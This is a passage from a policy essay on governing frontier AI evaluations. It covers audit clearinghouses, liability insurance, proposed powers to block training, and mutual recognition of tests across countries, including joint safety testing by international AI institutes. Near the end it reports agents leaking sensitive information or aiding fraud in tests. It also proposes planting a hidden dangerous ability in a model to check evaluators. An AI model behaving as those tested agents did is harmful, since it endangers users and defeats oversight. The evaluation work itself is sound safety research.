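The weakness is that paying the fees would be voluntary. Gujarat's plants, by contrast, had to submit an audit and, under the new rules, couldn't reject their auditor. A developer that expected the clearinghouse to assign it a strict auditor could stay out and hire its own. Congress could fix this by requiring the largest developers to take part, or by letting federal agencies buy only from companies that do.

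The clearinghouse would still face political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. One of them, *Slaughter*, arose from the president's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. If the president could replace the clearinghouse's leaders, the new leaders might assign a friendly auditor to a favoured company. A public lottery among qualified auditors would make this harder, though officials could still influence who qualifies.

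### Insurance instead of hired verifiers

The AI Frontiers essay, republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), proposes compulsory liability insurance for developers instead of verifiers they choose. A verifier that approves a dangerous model may lose its reputation, but an insurer would have to pay for the damage, so it would have a financial reason to examine the developer carefully, charge more for bad practices and refuse cover for the worst.

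The Institute for Law & AI has also published an argument about fire insurance that strengthens the case. Fireproofing a house also protects the neighbours, so the owner gains only part of the benefit and may spend too little on safety. A company that insures the whole street gains from every fire it prevents, so it has more reason to pay for prevention. An insurer that covered several AI developers might similarly fund safety research that no single developer would pay for.

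An insurer only cares about losses it has to pay. Suppose a policy pays up to $10 billion and the insurer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%. Its expected payout is $10 million a year, whether the catastrophe would cause $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion. The insurer would therefore have far too little reason to be strict about the worst risks from frontier models. If the law doesn't hold developers liable, the insurer may not have to pay for even the smaller losses. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance probably won't work without liability.

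Insurers also need information. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that they can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify its customers' security. An AI insurer would therefore have to hire evaluators. They would work for the insurer, which loses money if they are wrong, but there would still be very few of them.

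*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier companies jointly pay for a mutual insurer. The insurer would enforce standards, have companies review one another's incidents and pool safety research. The companies would have the expertise that ordinary insurers lack, and each could lose money through another's carelessness. But they would share an interest in keeping the standards cheap to meet.

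Insurance looks more promising for the hospital assistant, whose failures would be smaller and more frequent. Insurers could therefore learn from past claims, and a policy could cover most of the damage.

### Power to block training

In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would go beyond voluntary access, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier developers. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

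The plan's main advantage is that an evaluator's warning could have consequences. METR can now publish its disagreement with Anthropic, but the company decides whether to act on it and could end METR's access. A law could give evaluators a right to keep their access. It could also let the government act during training, before a company uses a dangerous model internally. None of the American arrangements in the table gives an evaluator or a regulator that much power over a frontier model.

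David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). A plausible argument supports the charge. A company that already employs safety teams and hosts evaluators can meet such requirements more easily than a new rival, and a company that helps design the rules can make them resemble what it already does. Anthropic could gain in both ways.

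The argument is weaker if the law applies only to the few developers with the strongest models. A waiting period would also restrict the leading companies first, so a company that only wanted to stay ahead would have little reason to want one. Legislators could reduce the remaining risk by setting the thresholds themselves and giving developers no say in choosing evaluators.

Political misuse may be the greater danger. The Trump administration has already made Anthropic suspend access to one model. Officials with the power to block training could use a safety finding as a pretext to punish a company that had offended them, or ignore a finding to help a company they favoured. The law should therefore require officials to give written reasons based on the evaluator's evidence, and let a court review that evidence in private.

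## Recognising another country's tests

The hospital assistant's vendor may want to sell it in Singapore, Britain and California, and could end up paying for three tests that ask much the same questions. Hospitals and regulators in one place could avoid some of this work by accepting one of four things from another:

- **A test method.** They use the same questions, settings and marking rule, but run the test themselves.
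- **An evaluator's accreditation.** They trust another country's finding that a testing firm is competent, but still commission their own test from it.
- **A test result.** They accept the firm's report and decide for themselves whether the score is good enough.
- **A decision.** They allow the product because another country has allowed it.

Suppose that in each place it takes 200 hours to write the dosing questions and agree on the answers, 75 to run the test, 40 to check the evaluator's competence, and 60 to review the evidence and decide. Three separate assessments would take 1,125 hours. If Singapore goes first, the other two could save the following:

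| What Britain and California accept | What they no longer have to do | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's accreditation | Check the firm's competence | 80 |
| The test method | Write the questions | 400 |
| The test result | Write the questions and run the test | 550 |
| The decision | Any of the work | 750 |

Accepting another country's accreditation of a testing firm saves the least time on any one product. But the same accreditation also applies to the firm's work for other clients, and few hospitals would accept a report from a firm whose competence nobody had checked.

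A shared testing method would still need local changes. American hospitals usually measure blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre, while British and Singaporean hospitals use millimoles per litre, which gives a number about 18 times smaller. An AI assistant that answers every insulin question correctly in Singapore could therefore make dangerous mistakes in California.

Accepting another country's decision carries the most risk, because it means accepting that country's threshold too. If the assistant counts as a medical device, California could not accept such a decision, because the FDA decides for the whole United States.

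The vendor can already reuse a method because Singapore's test sets are free. SB 813's rule on comparable audits from elsewhere could also let the vendor reuse some results in California.

### Accreditation across borders

Accreditation bodies have recognised one another's work for decades. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran an arrangement for laboratories and inspectors, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran one for certifiers. ANAB, an American accreditation body, dates both arrangements to 2000 on its page *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over from ILAC and IAF. IAF (2026) says one recognition arrangement now covers everything the old ones did.

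Suppose UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, accredits a laboratory that tests AI, and a hospital in Singapore receives one of the laboratory's reports. Experts from other countries' accreditation bodies have examined UKAS, and Singapore's accreditation body has agreed to treat UKAS's accreditations as equivalent to its own. Under this principle, which UKAS calls "accredited once, accepted everywhere", the hospital can rely on the laboratory's competence without sending anyone to Britain to inspect it.

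The slogan overstates what the arrangement can do, because its members are accreditation bodies, not governments. A regulator can still require a local test unless its own law or policy rules that out.

The arrangement also doesn't automatically cover Singapore's five accredited AI testing firms. The country's member is the Singapore Accreditation Council, but AI Verify Foundation accredited the firms under its own scheme. California's designations will come from a state agency, so they will fall outside the arrangement too. A firm that wanted recognition abroad could seek separate accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, if an accreditation body offered it for AI tests.

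This system suits a private firm that tests hospital assistants much better than a state laboratory that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. The private firm can show assessors its questions, records and staff qualifications, and can explain its method to a foreign buyer in its report. The National Security Agency can't do this with its classified cyber benchmark. The system is open to public laboratories, so Britain could accredit UK AISI, but the assessors would need security clearance. Foreign governments would still have to accept a score on questions they had never seen.

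A government might accept a close ally's results without seeing the tests, as intelligence agencies do when they exchange conclusions without revealing their sources. Governments extend that kind of trust to few countries. The tests that matter most to people abroad, such as those for whether a model can help build a biological weapon, are therefore among the hardest for other governments to recognise.

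### Singapore's mapping to the American framework

In October 2023 Singapore's IMDA and the American standards agency NIST published a mapping between AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The mapping matches related items in the two documents. If the hospital assistant's vendor has recorded for AI Verify how a doctor can override the assistant, it can look up where that evidence belongs in NIST's framework and reuse it. This saves paperwork, especially for a small company without a compliance department.

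Neither agency promised to accept what the other had approved, so matching items in their frameworks does not amount to recognition. There was also little for the other agency to accept from NIST, whose framework is voluntary and which does not certify companies that follow it. Matching items can also require different amounts of evidence. Both frameworks might include bias testing, for example, but one buyer might accept a test with 50 prompts while another wanted 5,000.

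The mapping could still be a useful first step. Officials who have compared two frameworks line by line know where they differ, and could use those differences to negotiate a common test. The proposed standard ISO/IEC 42119-8 would go further by giving both countries the same method.

### One audit for five regulators

Medical device regulators share audit reports as well as methods. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, a single audit covers how a manufacturer designs and makes its devices, and regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Japan can all use the report. The audit combines an international standard, ISO 13485, with each country's extra requirements, as SimplerQMS's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* explains.

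The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) counts 7,357 active facilities in the programme and 15 organisations that can audit them. Auditors carried out 31,426 audits in 82 countries between January 2018 and May 2025, or about 350 a month. The saving is hard to calculate because many manufacturers sell in only some of the five countries, and regulators would not have inspected every factory themselves.

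The programme took about four years to become fully operational after a working group began work on it in 2012. Only Canada requires manufacturers to use it, according to Emergo by UL (2025), a consultancy. Canada's rule guarantees auditors a market, and a manufacturer that has to pay for the audit anyway can also use it in the other countries. California's voluntary scheme for AI evaluators does not guarantee them customers.

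Countries can benefit from the programme without becoming full members. Malaysia accepts its reports as evidence when companies register devices, and Singapore's device regulator said it would apply for full membership in the second half of 2026, according to MedDeviceGuide (2026).

The five regulators still make their own decisions about each device, which probably made the agreement easier to reach. Canada can accept an auditor's report on a factory without adopting America's view of how much risk a patient should bear. AI regulators could copy this arrangement by using ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, as the common core of each audit and adding a short list of questions for each country.

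However, the French breast implant maker PIP passed audits of its procedures for years while it used an unapproved gel, so regulators would need to combine a shared audit with a test of the product.

### Less recognition for deeper tests

Under the Common Criteria arrangement, which covers the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards, countries recognise certificates for the product itself. The arrangement had 36 participating countries by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. The latest count there of national schemes issuing certificates was 18, in March 2023. The remaining countries accept certificates without issuing any.

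Common Criteria grades how thoroughly an evaluator examined a product, from level 1 to level 7. The participants don't recognise every level:

| Certificate | What other participants recognise |
|---|---|
| Level 1 or 2 | The full level |
| Up to level 4, following a shared profile for that type of product | The full level |
| Level 3 or above, without a shared profile | Level 2 only |

The rules come from Common Criteria's *Certified Products*. A shared profile is a document in which international experts set the security requirements and checks for one type of product. If a company gets a smart card certified at level 5 without such a profile, other participants need only recognise it at level 2. The company may have paid for months of extra examination that brings it no extra recognition under the arrangement.

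The limit makes sense because a deeper examination depends more on the evaluator's judgement, and governments may not want to rely on foreign evaluators for their most sensitive systems. A similar limit would suit AI. Countries could accept one another's routine benchmarks first, then add more demanding tests as they agree on a detailed method for each type of product. A profile for medical chatbots would be feasible early on, but one for sabotage by frontier models would have to wait until evaluators agree on how to measure it.

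Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019 because demand was low and its cybersecurity agency thought that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant. Britain still accepts other countries' certificates. A small country could similarly rely on foreign AI evaluations instead of paying for its own laboratory, but this works only while enough other countries are willing to do the testing.

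Common Criteria certificates normally stay on the list of certified products for five years. That is longer than ChatGPT has existed, so an AI agreement would need much shorter limits and a rule about which updates end recognition.

### How Switzerland lost recognition

An agreement between the European Union and Switzerland, in force since 2002, let each side accept the other's product certificates in about 20 sectors, including medical devices. A Swiss manufacturer could sell its devices in the EU almost as if it were based there.

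The part of the EU-Swiss agreement on medical devices lapsed on 26 May 2021, when the EU's stricter Medical Device Regulation began to apply. The two sides needed to update the agreement to match the new rules, but the EU had made such updates depend on progress towards a broader treaty with Switzerland. The Swiss government ended the talks on that treaty the same day.

Swiss manufacturers then needed a representative inside the EU and new labels for their products, and the EU stopped recognising device certificates from Swiss certifiers, although nobody had found that Swiss devices had become less safe. Switzerland continued to accept devices with EU certificates because its hospitals depended on them.

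An agreement on AI tests could fail in the same way. Politics can interrupt cooperation even between close allies, as when UK AISI temporarily lost access to new models after a reported White House request. Countries could limit the damage by agreeing in advance that existing certificates stay valid for a year if the agreement ends. They could also follow Switzerland and accept good foreign tests without demanding anything in return, a policy no other government can veto.

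### Three laboratories, one model

The main group working on common methods for advanced AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its current name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

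The network's first joint test gives the clearest evidence of how far results can differ between laboratories. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They published the scores in International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*:

| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
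|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |

The gap in mathematics arose largely because the institutes' software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and because the institutes set different limits on how much the model could write. They found this by sharing their code and reading the model's answers together. Correcting these differences reduced the largest gap from 6.5 percentage points to 1.6.

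The gap in reading came from choices about how to run the test. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. No team made a mistake, but if a regulator had set a pass mark of 80%, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in the other two countries.

These were easy public benchmarks, and the institutes could freely share everything about them. Laboratories that used secret questions on a closed model would find it much harder to explain a similar gap.

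### More languages and AI agents

The network's next joint test, in early 2025, covered ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested whether Mistral Large and Gemma 2 would refuse harmful requests. Human markers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English.

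The markers sometimes disagreed on what counted as harmful. In one case, the model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection. The French marker thought the answer contained usable instructions, but the English marker did not.

Differences in local law caused another difficulty. One prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright expired in Canada in 2016 but lasts until the end of 2035 in Britain. Supplying the full poem could therefore be legal in Canada but illegal in Britain, so even a perfectly translated test would need a different answer key for each country.

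The institutes also compared human markers with a language model that judged the same answers. The model and the human markers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. A country that accepted an automated score from abroad would need to know whether anyone had checked the model's marking in that country's language.

In July 2025 the network moved on to testing AI agents, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. One part tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents behaved safely in about 40% of English tasks, and that the best result for either model in any language was about 57%. The two AI judges disagreed with human markers about 23% and 28% of the time, and were usually more lenient.

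In the other part, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office tested how well two models could solve hacking challenges, varying one setting at a time to see which ones changed the results. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of benchmark mattered most. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, made almost no difference. UK AISI has found elsewhere that such limits can matter a great deal, so this result may not apply to stronger models.

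Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt one model but not the other. Seah and colleagues identify the affected model as Model E, while UK AISI names Model F in its summary. The mistake matters little here, but a regulator that relied on a summary of a foreign test could reject the wrong product.

Countries can share a testing method without running the tests together. The United States was not listed as a participant in the tests of languages or agents, but the hacking tests used software from NIST's centre for one of the two benchmarks.

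### Common guidance and secret questions

The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to mark every model's answers by the same rules, but allows more freedom over prompts and settings because the best prompt for one model may make another look weaker than it is. Evaluators should decide in advance whether to compare models under identical conditions or to find the most each can do, and should record every change.

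This advice addresses the cause of the gap in the reading test, but it would not settle which score a regulator should accept, because the guidance does not cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out red-teaming, most of the problems specific to testing agents, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, which include some of the most important tests for frontier models. The network plans to work on agents next.

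The guidance also recommends keeping questions or answers private where possible, so that developers can't train on them. But foreign regulators need enough information to trust the result. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute suggests that evaluators explain their purpose and method clearly but withhold details that could help someone carry out an attack or contaminate the test.

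Ordinary laboratories also build trust through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends several laboratories the same sample, such as water with a known amount of lead, and compares their answers. AI institutes could do the same with an open-weight model that an organiser had trained to have a hidden dangerous ability. Each institute would use its own secret questions and report only whether it found the ability and how serious it was. If the British and American institutes repeatedly reached the right answer, Singapore would have some reason to accept their results without seeing the questions. The institutes would need to repeat the exercise often, because success with one year's model would be weak evidence that they could test the next year's.
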